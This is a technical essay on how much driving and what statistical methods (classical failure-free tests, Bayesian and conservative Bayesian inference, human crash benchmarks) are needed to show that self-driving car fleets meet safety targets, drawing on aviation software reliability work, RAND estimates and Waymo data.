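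The crash-free test can also fail a fleet that is safer than claimed. If the example fleet were twice as safe as claimed, it would still have a 78 percent chance of crashing at least once in 30 million miles and so failing the test. To give such a fleet roughly an 80 percent chance of passing, the assessor would have to allow up to 12 crashes in 194 million miles, which would take more than 19 years to drive.

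### Constant rates and independent crashes

The test is still valid if the crash rate varies from street to street and hour to hour, as long as it has the same mix of conditions as later service. The fleet in the previous section that doubled its night driving had 0.5 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles by day but 1.4 overall, which is above its limit. It would have a 1.5 percent chance of passing a 30-million-mile test with its mix of day and night driving, but a 22 percent chance if the whole test were by day.

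Crashes are not independent when one cause produces several of them. Suppose serious crashes come in groups of five, each group caused by one faulty map or one update sent to every car. A fleet exactly at its limit then has one group per 50 million miles on average. Its chance of driving 30 million miles without a crash is 55 percent, not the 5 percent the formula gives. For a fleet whose cars all run the same software, independence seems the more worrying of the two assumptions, because a crash-free record can't show whether it holds.

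### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation faced the problem long before the car industry did. Two 1993 papers argued that nobody could test flight-critical software long enough to show that it met its targets.

Software fails at random times because the inputs that expose its design errors arrive unpredictably. Butler and Finelli used this fact in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to calculate test times for a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so waiting for a single failure would take over 1.1 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. The more familiar aviation limit of one failure per billion hours allows ten times as many failures, but showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets it would still require running 10,000 units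 for 34 years without a failure.

Testers normally fix the errors they find, but extrapolating from the resulting improvement can still predict impractically long testing times. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 corrections, but finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the errors that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure about once every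 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli also considered having three teams write the same program separately and letting the three versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers could believe the system is over 300 times as reliable as it is. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving the whole system reliable.

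Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and revises them as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts from a particular form of complete ignorance, the probability of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is 50 percent, and a 50 percent chance of a billion more requires a billion failure-free hours first. By the same rule, the example fleet has a 75 percent chance of a crash-free fourth year after its 30 million crash-free miles. An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence can expect longer failure-free operation, but the claim then depends mostly on those reasons.

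Certifiers of airliner software responded by setting requirements for development practice instead of a target failure probability. They stated in their guidance that methods for estimating the probability of software errors did not yield enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought these requirements fell far short of providing the assurance needed. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that no single program had to be so reliable. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, did not let plant designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

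In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether developers could trust the simulator and the program that decides which answers are correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, and its proposed successor needed one in a billion.

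### RAND's mileages for cars

The example fleet's limit of two crashes per million hours is 2,000 times less demanding than one per billion. But *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, showed that road vehicles still face the problem when the claim is about deaths. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the test mileages at 95 percent confidence.

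| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

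The 275 million miles come from the failure-free formula. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover them. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for components. At that confidence level, the required distance would fall to 64 million miles, but a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would pass the test half the time.

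The 8.8 billion miles is the distance needed to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A count of x random events has a standard deviation of about √x, so its 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96√x. For that margin to be a fifth of the count, x has to be about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need 400 years to drive. The example fleet would have to drive 960 million miles to measure a rate near its limit with the same precision.

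The smaller a car's safety advantage over human drivers, the more miles it takes to demonstrate. A car that is 20 percent safer would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it, or 5 billion for a 50 percent chance. A car that is 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles for an 80 percent chance. These figures are optimistic because the calculation treats the human fatality rate as exactly known.

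Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. The injury column looks less hopeless. Four million miles is a practical distance for a test fleet, but a fleet with the human injury rate would average three injuries over that distance rather than none.

### What a large fleet changes

In December 2025 members of the System Safety mailing list argued over whether this result still mattered. In the thread that began the argument, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) found nothing dated in the RAND paper's questions or calculations, but regretted that it cited neither of the 1993 papers. Derek Jones, quoted by Chambers (2025) in the same thread, called the 400 years "just silly" and asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8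 billion miles in 14 years, and Tesla alone was selling over a million cars a year.

Strigini replied that the RAND calculation concerns a car still waiting for approval, not the question of whether a car already on the road in large numbers has proved safe enough. In Strigini's comparison with aviation, the accident record shows that most types of large airliner have been safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to decide whether it will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

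Both are right about their own questions. By Jones's numbers, the 100,000 cars would drive 625 million miles a year. At the human death rate, they would be involved in about seven deaths a year. If they were ten times as dangerous, there would be about 68, and the difference would be plain within months. A large fleet can therefore quickly reveal that a car is very dangerous, but only after people have died. Distinguishing a car that is slightly safer than human drivers from one that is slightly more dangerous would still take many years.

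Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot programmes between testing and general release, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. Pilots would limit the harm while evidence is gathered, though a small pilot gathers it slowly. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, noted that software updates, perhaps weekly, may invalidate the earlier record of a fleet of any size.

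### Ways to shorten the test

The easiest way to shorten a test is to require less confidence. ISO 21448, the standard for harm that arises without a fault, uses the failure-free formula in an example but sets no minimum confidence. Betschinske and colleagues give the example's confidence as 67 percent and say that 99 percent would require 4.6 times the distance, but that factor corresponds to 63 percent, not 67. At 63 percent confidence, the example fleet would need only 10 million crash-free miles, but a fleet whose crash rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test 37 percent of the time.

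Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing field tests. Their test case was an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason, which may cause a rear-end collision. One of the ten ways is to count an event more frequent than collisions. If one needless braking in 50 leads to a collision, the permitted rate of needless braking is 50 times the permitted rate of collisions, and the test can be 50 times shorter. Engineers can also count how often the software wrongly predicts a collision, then estimate separately how often such a prediction makes the car brake. The error risks of the two estimates add up, so two results at 97.5 percent confidence give at least 95 percent confidence together.

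This works only if the ratios are right for the new car. Ratios from an older model may not apply, and Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to correct them. A car that drives itself all the time also affects which situations it gets into, and therefore the ratios. Using this method for the example fleet would require knowing how many minor robotaxi collisions correspond to one serious injury, which is hard to learn before serious injuries have happened.

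Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses. The analyst measures how close each near miss came to a collision, fits a curve to the closest ones, and extrapolates to contact. In studies by Åsljung and colleagues, this method needed much less driving than the standard test to produce rates consistent with traffic statistics. However, the estimates depended heavily on the choice of closeness measure.

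Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets engineers examine results as they arrive without raising the error rate. Its main benefit is that they need not restart the test after a crash. It seldom shortens a test without a crash. At 99 percent confidence, such a test could be shorter than the failure-free formula requires only if the engineers accepted at least a 92 percent chance of rejecting a system that was good enough.

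The remaining proposals include driving on deliberately difficult routes, replaying old recordings through new software, and testing selected scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues rated the alternatives, by their own account subjectively, and concluded that none could fully replace field testing. They also quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, on cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person. The draft suggests about as much road testing for these cars as for current driver-assistance systems. That may be all manufacturers can afford, but it does not follow from the formula, in which a lower permitted failure rate requires more miles.

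### Replacing miles with images

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate for neural networks that requires no access to their internal workings. A public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the network must withstand. The developer then estimates the failure probability from samples, which is the difficult part. Separating the two steps is sensible because it prevents developers from choosing a limit to suit their results.

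Their example is the camera network of an automatic emergency brake, which they hold to aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. The developer collects images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, adds random glare, scratches or sensor noise to each, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for every altered image. The developer then fits a normal curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses it to calculate the probability that a disturbance will cause an error. Finally, the developer averages the probabilities over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

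Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1. For an error margin t and confidence C, it requires

n = −ln(1 − C) / (2t²)

With a margin of one in a billion and 99 percent confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that processed a million images a second would need 73,000 years. An exact test that counted failures would need about 4.6 × 10⁹ images with no failures, which the same computer could process in under an hour and a half. The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including ones that vary far more than a very rare failure can.

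Levy and Perl rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which they concede is very conservative. They write that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't do the calculation. They could not simply switch to the exact test, because their method infers failures from the fitted curve instead of counting them. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. In one check they cite, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That error is small for most purposes, but it is more than a million times the limit they want to certify.

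The limit is also per hour, while the samples are individual images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if a single misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times stricter than the hourly limit. Butler and Finelli made this conversion in 1993. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no test of a real one.

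A larger sample would not solve the problem of how the images are chosen. The developer uses only pictures that the network already classifies correctly, and measures how easily a disturbance makes the network misclassify them. The sample would never include a picture of the two fitters behind their plasterboard, which the car's software took for part of a van.

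## Combining operating experience with earlier evidence

Before a road test starts, developers usually know a good deal about a car's safety from simulations, checks on individual safety systems and earlier car models. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results to give the probability that a safety claim is true, which the results alone cannot provide. The main difficulty is expressing the earlier knowledge in numbers.

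### Updating a failure rate

The assessor first gives each possible crash rate a probability, and these probabilities form the prior. Once the driving record has been observed, the assessor multiplies each prior probability by the probability of that record at that crash rate, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

Suppose the example fleet's rate is either 0.1 or 2 serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles, and the assessor thinks the two equally likely. The chance of a year without such a crash is 90 percent at the lower rate and 14 percent at the higher rate. After one such year, the probability that the fleet has the lower rate is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.14), or about 87 percent.

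A crash rate can take any value, so the prior has to be a curve over all possible rates, and analysts often pick one that makes the mathematics easy. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that such a curve adds unjustified assumptions. These assumptions do little harm when the record contains many crashes, because the data outweigh the prior, but when there are no crashes or only one, the shape of the curve can determine the result.

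Two common priors give quite different results for the example fleet. The uniform prior treats every crash probability per mile from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. After 10 million crash-free miles, the probability that the fleet meets its limit is 63 percent with the uniform prior and 84 percent with the Jeffreys prior. Reaching 95 percent takes 30 million crash-free miles with the uniform prior and 19 million with the Jeffreys prior. Neither prior describes anyone's real opinion, because before the first mile the probability of meeting the limit is one in 10 million with the uniform prior and about one in 5,000 with the Jeffreys prior.

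### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor than a full prior distribution. The assessor chooses a goal ε (epsilon), a crash rate lower than the claimed limit p, and states a confidence θ (theta) that the fleet already meets that goal. The assessor also sets a floor p_l, a rate so low that no real fleet could have a lower one. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim once the driving evidence is included, so an assessor who holds any other of these priors can be at least that confident.

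Early versions of the method covered only systems that had not failed in testing. Since self-driving cars do crash, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to records with failures. The 2020 paper gives the theorem in full. After k crashes in n miles, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

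θ·L(x₁) / [θ·L(x₁) + (1 − θ)·L(x₃)], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

L(x) is the likelihood of the record at rate x. The worst prior puts probability θ on a rate x₁ between the floor and the goal, and probability 1 − θ on a rate x₃ at or above the limit.

If the fleet meets its goal, a pessimist who accepts only the assessor's statements would assume the permitted rate that makes the record least likely, so that the record is the weakest possible evidence that the goal was met. If the fleet misses its goal, the pessimist would assume that it also exceeds the limit, at the rate that makes the record most likely. The pessimist gives no probability to rates between the goal and the limit, where the claim would be true even though the developers had missed their goal.

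With no crashes, x₁ is the goal and x₃ is a rate just above the limit. The worst case is a slightly bad car rather than a terrible one, because a terrible car would almost certainly have crashed. If the higher rate in the two-rate example were 10 crashes per 10 million miles, one crash-free year would raise confidence from 50 to 99.995 percent. If the higher rate were barely over 1, the same year would raise confidence only to 71 percent.

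If the assessor claims a rate stricter than the goal, the lowest confidence is zero however far the fleet drives, because nothing the assessor has stated supports such a claim. The worst prior also depends on the measure, so Zhao and colleagues warn against using the prior that is worst for one measure to assess another. Suppose θ is 0.5, the goal is a tenth of the limit, and the example fleet has driven 30 million miles without a crash. The lowest confidence that the fleet meets the limit is then 94 percent. The prior that gives the highest expected crash rate places the half of its probability that misses the goal at about 0.53 crashes per 10 million miles. That is still below the limit, so an assessor who used this prior to be cautious would conclude that the fleet was certain to meet the limit.

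### What the example fleet would have to drive

Let the goal be ten times better than the claim, or one serious-injury crash per 100 million miles, and let the assessor want 95 percent confidence. For rates this small, solving the theorem for the mileage gives

n ≈ { k·ln(p/x₁) + ln[0.95(1 − θ) / (0.05θ)] } / (p − x₁)

x₁ is the goal when there are no crashes (k = 0) and the floor in the one-crash cases below. The table gives the total distance in millions of miles, including the miles before the crash.

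| Confidence θ before the test | No crash | One crash, floor of 10⁻¹⁰ per mile | One crash, floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 99 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 77 | 192 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 69 | 184 |

Without a crash, the amount of driving required depends on θ, not on the floor. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence needs ten months of driving, and one who starts with 95 percent needs none. After a crash, θ hardly matters, and each tenfold reduction in the floor adds about 23 million miles. This is because the pessimist now assumes that a good fleet would be as good as the floor allows, so a lower floor makes a single crash stronger evidence that this fleet is not a good one.

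The 8.3 million miles alone are a weak test. A fleet with a crash rate just over the limit would have a 44 percent chance of driving them without a crash, compared with 5 percent for the 30 million miles of the classical test. Most of the final confidence comes from the assessor's prior opinion. The method guards against unjustified detail in the prior, but it can't correct a θ that is too high.

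### Comparison with RAND's mileages

Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to RAND's human death rate, with a goal 100 times better and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. The conservative method needs 69 million miles without a death if θ is 0.9 and 476 million if θ is 0.1, compared with 275 million in the classical test. The distances become practical for less demanding claims. If a farm or factory vehicle has to fail less than once in 1,000 miles and its goal is ten times better, a θ of 0.9 reduces the test from about 3,000 miles to about 830.

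Once people have died, the comparison reverses, and the conservative method requires more miles than the uniform prior. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a fleet has been involved in 43 deaths and that the claim to be supported is a death rate of one per 115 million miles, 20 percent below the human rate. Supporting it takes 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 79 billion with the conservative method, even when θ is 0.9. They also list RAND's figure of 5 billion miles, but that is for the easier claim that the rate is below the human one.

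They defend the longer distance on grounds of public safety, which is hard to accept when the distance is this large. A fleet with 43 deaths in 79 billion miles has one death per 1.8 billion miles. That rate is one-sixteenth of the limit, and almost anyone would take it as overwhelming evidence that the fleet meets the limit. The worst prior gives no probability to rates near the observed one. It allows only a nearly perfect fleet, which would practically never have 43 deaths, and a fleet just over the limit, which would have had almost 700. Neither explains the record, but the calculation can only divide the probability between them.

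### Miles that are not independent

All these figures assume that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an approach that lets assessors express doubt about this assumption. Using a nuclear protection system as an example, Salako and Zhao concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also covers vehicles and records that include failures.

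The two unknowns in their model are the chance x that any given mile contains a failure and the chance λ (lambda) that a mile with a failure is followed by another mile with a failure. If λ equals x, the miles are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, perhaps because the car has driven into conditions it handles badly, or because a first error has corrupted the software's internal state. The assessor states how likely clustering is.

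Suppose the example fleet's assessor has a θ of 0.9 and gives clustering a 1 percent chance. The lowest confidence in the claim rises to 98 percent after about 45 million crash-free miles and then falls. It drops below 95 percent at about 156 million miles and is 38 percent after 500 million.

Crash-free miles lower confidence here because a pessimist can attribute them to perfectly clustered failures, and further crash-free miles never make that explanation less likely. If failures cluster perfectly, every mile turns out like the first, so a fleet that completes its first mile without a crash will never crash, whatever its nominal crash rate. A fleet exactly at its goal, however, would be expected to have had about five crashes in 500 million miles.

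A car that crashes once is not expected to crash on every later mile, but Salako and Zhao point to ordinary problems that would produce a similar record, such as a test that included only easy situations or a monitoring system that overlooked failures. An assessor should probably check the records if a fleet designed for one serious injury per 100 million miles reports none in half a billion.

A crash can therefore raise confidence in the long run, because a crash-free mile after it rules out perfect clustering, and enough further driving can then bring confidence close to certainty. Confidence also does not collapse if the system might contain no faults, which is conceivable for a simple reactor trip system. An assessor who is 70 percent sure that such a system is fault-free, and gives clustering a 1 percent chance, can approach but not exceed 98.6 percent confidence through failure-free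 tests. Salako and Zhao do not allow for the possibility that driving software is fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken what an assessor can conclude from them. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without failing. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99 percent confident that the system fails fewer than 4.7 times per 100,000 tests. If there is a 0.35 percent chance of clustering, the assessor can be 99 percent confident only that it fails no more than once in ten tests. If the assessor thinks clustering is at least as likely as the system meeting its goal, a few isolated failures reduce the lower bound on confidence to zero, and further testing cannot raise it. Salako and Zhao advise assessors in that position to find stronger evidence before they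 start testing.

### Logs that do not record the type of failure

Operators often know that something failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how this affects the assessment of a safety monitor, a program that checks each manoeuvre the planning software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm by intervening needlessly, or miss a hazard by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. Once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so to tell which error occurred, analysts have to reconstruct it from the recorded data. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, they find two false alarms and two misses, where a coarse log would record only four failures.

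Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems. These cover logs that record the type of failure and logs that don't, and assessors who can justify either a floor for the total failure probability or a separate floor for each type. In their scenarios, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor fails less than about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95 percent confidence in a somewhat looser limit. If the monitor has not failed, the assessor needs the same number of decisions under all four theorems. The monitor then fails once, after about 900 billion failure-free decisions. The table shows roughly how many more failure-free decisions would restore 95 percent confidence.

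| | Floor for the total only | Separate floor for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Log without the type of failure | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Log with the type of failure | No number is enough | 10 trillion |

Suppose the failure was a false alarm. With a detailed log, the pessimist can assume that a good monitor hardly ever raises false alarms but misses hazards as often as the goal permits. Both the false alarm and the long run without failures are then evidence that the monitor isn't good. With a coarse log, the pessimist can choose only the total failure probability, and a value low enough to make the failure unlikely for a good monitor also makes the long run likely. If the assessor has set a floor only for the total, the detailed log even lets the pessimist assume that a good monitor never raises false alarms, so a single one proves that this monitor isn't good.

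An assessor who applies the worst-case method to a coarse log may therefore be less cautious than intended. The method's guarantee covers only priors used with the same data and the same model. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the lowest confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the smallest result. Two unlabelled failures have three possible combinations.

Under this result, an assessor with a floor only for the total could be 95 percent confident after one unlabelled failure, while knowing that confidence would drop to zero if the failure turned out to be a false alarm, and also if it turned out to be a miss. This cannot happen with a single complete prior, because the confidence without the label is then an average of the confidences with each label. The finding seems to be as much a reason for caution about worst-case priors as about logs. Operators should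 still record the type of each failure, and assessors should look for evidence on each type separately. Salako and Muhammad have not yet linked the monitor's failure probability to crashes per mile, and their model assumes that the analysts labelled every failure correctly.

### Different roads and different vehicles

Peter Popov of City St George's, University of London, objects to using one crash rate for all miles. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that assessors can seldom show that future driving will have the same mix of conditions as the test. Popov's model has a separate rate r for each operating condition and a share s of the miles driven in it:

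overall rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₘrₘ

The assessor is unsure of both the accident rate in each condition and the share of miles driven in it, and updates both. Popov (2026), a keynote talk in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives an example with five invented vehicles that each drive 100 miles in a mixture of five conditions. The assessor expects a tenth of the miles to be in the riskiest condition, but the vehicles drive a quarter of them there. Because none has an accident, the estimated rate falls in every condition. With Popov's numbers, however, the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles, because the vehicles drive more than expected where accidents are likely. An assessor who knew only that the fleet had driven 500 miles without an accident would have reported an improvement. The rates are far higher than those of real cars, but the same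 thing can happen when crashes are rare, as with the fleet that doubled its night driving.

The model in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) can also estimate the accident rate of a single vehicle. It takes the rate in each condition from the whole fleet's data and the share of each condition from the vehicle's own journeys. In the five-vehicle example, the expected rate is about 1.9 accidents per 1,000 miles for the first vehicle and 2.6 for the third, and the fleet average describes neither well.

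Popov also compared this model with conservative Bayesian inference. With no accidents, the conservative method was slightly more optimistic than the model. With two accidents in 500 miles, it was so pessimistic that Popov calls it too "brittle" for practical use. Salako and Muhammad reply that the conservative method would have been conservative if it had included the operating conditions. They are right, but an assessor can include only the conditions that somebody has thought of.

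Popov's model needs a complete prior for the rate in every condition and another for the shares, and the example uses standard, convenient curves for all of them. Conservative inference was designed to avoid such assumptions. Dividing the data by condition makes them more influential. At its limit, the example fleet would go several years without a crash in most of the five conditions, where the estimate would depend largely on the prior. Popov also assumes that evidence about one condition does not change the estimate for another, although a car that drives unexpectedly badly in rain may well be worse than expected in fog.

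### Where θ and the floor come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. The assessor would reduce that fraction to be cautious, and might raise it again after failure-free simulation. Automated cars have little of this history. Showing with 95 percent statistical confidence that even one earlier model met the example fleet's goal would take 300 million crash-free miles.

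They put more hope in simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Such a subsystem might have saved the two fitters, since it would only need to detect that something was in the way, not recognise people behind the plasterboard. But θ refers to the whole car, so the assessor also has to show that the subsystem would prevent nearly all serious crashes, including those where stopping is the wrong response.

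Another possible source is the record of disengagements, when a test car hands control to its human driver or the driver takes over. The 2019 study fitted statistical models to 51 months of these data from Waymo and found them potentially valuable for planning tests. Zhao and colleagues later argued against treating the trend in disengagements as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, they overlook dangers that happen to cause no harm, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. A forecast from carefully cleaned data could help to set θ, but researchers have rarely checked whether such models' 99 percent confidence forecasts come true 99 percent of the time.

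Expert judgment is the remaining option. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods in which an interviewer presents experts with possible failures, asks how much each would surprise them, and converts the answers into probabilities. Analysts for the American reactor risk study NUREG-1150 used formal elicitation for quantities on which they had too little data. Elicitation is useful for making judgments open, repeatable and less biased, but it is not meant to discover a correct prior, and the calculation is sensitive to small differences in the prior. In the example fleet's table, raising θ from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces the required mileage from 8.3 million miles to none. Interviews probably cannot distinguish those two levels of confidence about an event that happens once in 100 million miles. Popov is sceptical of expert judgment about learned components in general, because they often have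 no formal specification and may change with retraining.

The floor looks easier to justify. Zhao and colleagues would base it on accidents that even perfect software could not prevent, such as a tyre bursting on a motorway. But their value of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile is surely too low. At that rate, all American driving would produce one death in more than 300 years. A much higher floor can be justified for the example fleet, because its count includes every serious-injury crash regardless of blame, and some drivers will run into its cars whatever the software does. With a floor of one crash per billion miles, the distance required after one crash falls from 192 million miles to 54 million.

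For a safety monitor, Salako and Muhammad cite tests of pedestrian detectors, including a study that evaluated 16 of them on six sets of images and found persistent errors. These errors are good evidence that the floor is not zero, but they cannot distinguish a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻¹⁵. Salako and Muhammad advise an assessor who is unwilling to rule out very low rates to reduce the floor, to zero if necessary. In the theorem for crash rates, however, a floor of zero means that after a single crash the lowest confidence stays at zero permanently.

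### Whether the worst case can guide a decision

Popov's complaint about brittleness is justified for the two-point prior. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the example fleet must drive 192 million miles with one crash to reach 95 percent confidence. A fleet at the limit would have at most one crash over that distance only about once in ten million attempts. A regulator who insisted on the worst case would keep a good fleet off the road for years because of a prior that nobody holds.

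Zhao and colleagues note that the assessor can make the method less pessimistic by adding further justified beliefs. Suppose that, of the 90 percent confidence in the goal, the assessor assigns 80 percentage points to rates between one crash per billion miles and one per 100 million. This means only that a fleet that meets the goal is probably not close to perfect, which should be easier to justify than a θ of 0.9. The same worst-case reasoning then requires about 55 million miles after one crash, even with the floor still at 10⁻¹⁵.

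Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation over the full range of θ and floor values the assessor considers defensible. If the fleet passes throughout that range, the exact values do not matter. If it passes at θ = 0.95 but fails at θ = 0.9, the decision depends on the assessor's opinion, and the regulator should ask for more driving or better evidence about the design.

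## Comparing a deployed fleet with human drivers

Prior opinions matter less once a fleet has driven far enough. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. The example fleet would need 27 years to drive that far. An analyst can count the serious crashes over that distance and compare them with the number human drivers would have had on the same streets. The robotaxis' crashes are easy to count, so most of the work is in estimating the human number, which is also the subject of most of the disagreement.

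### Outcomes that both sides record

The analyst first has to find a type of crash that appears in the records of both the fleet and human drivers. Since 2021, the American vehicle regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park, which a human driver would be unlikely to report to the police. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

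Comparing crash rates that count different things can reverse the result. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, counting every contact. Human drivers have about 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles around San Francisco and 4.0 around Los Angeles. These rates make the robotaxis look worse than human drivers, but only Waymo's rate includes contacts that were not reported to police.

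Waymo therefore compares crashes that injure anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that kill someone or cause what American police forms call an incapacitating injury. It stopped comparing crashes with any property damage after the reporting rules changed in June 2025. Companies may now leave some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage out of their reports, but not those in which their own vehicle struck something. No data on human drivers have the same exclusions.

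Even serious-injury crashes are not counted in the same way for both groups. For human drivers, Waymo counts every crash in which the police recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. For its own cars, it requests the police report only if its initial report to NHTSA described the injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police recorded the injury that way too. A crash in which the officer recorded an incapacitating injury would therefore count for a human driver, but not for Waymo if Waymo had initially reported the injury as moderate.

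### Building the human benchmark

The human benchmark is the number of crashed vehicles divided by the number of miles driven. In *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues derived such rates from police reports for the areas where robotaxis operate. Waymo uses their figures for passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little.

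The human benchmark should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but its crash rate is twice a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

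The mileage for human drivers is an estimate and is sometimes doubtful. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of human drivers in police-reported crashes around Phoenix hardly changed, but the official mileage fell by 18 percent, so the human crash rate rose by more than a fifth. Around San Francisco, the mileage rose and the crash rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage. They used the figures after checking that their conclusions did not depend on them.

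Analysts then have to allow for unreported crashes. A study for NHTSA estimated that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo in effect divides the reported human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. This correction increases Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes, relative to human drivers, from 74 to 82 percent. The 32 percent figure is national and may be wrong for a particular city, and Waymo gives no error band for it. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Some of those probably go unreported too, which would bias the comparison slightly against the robotaxis.

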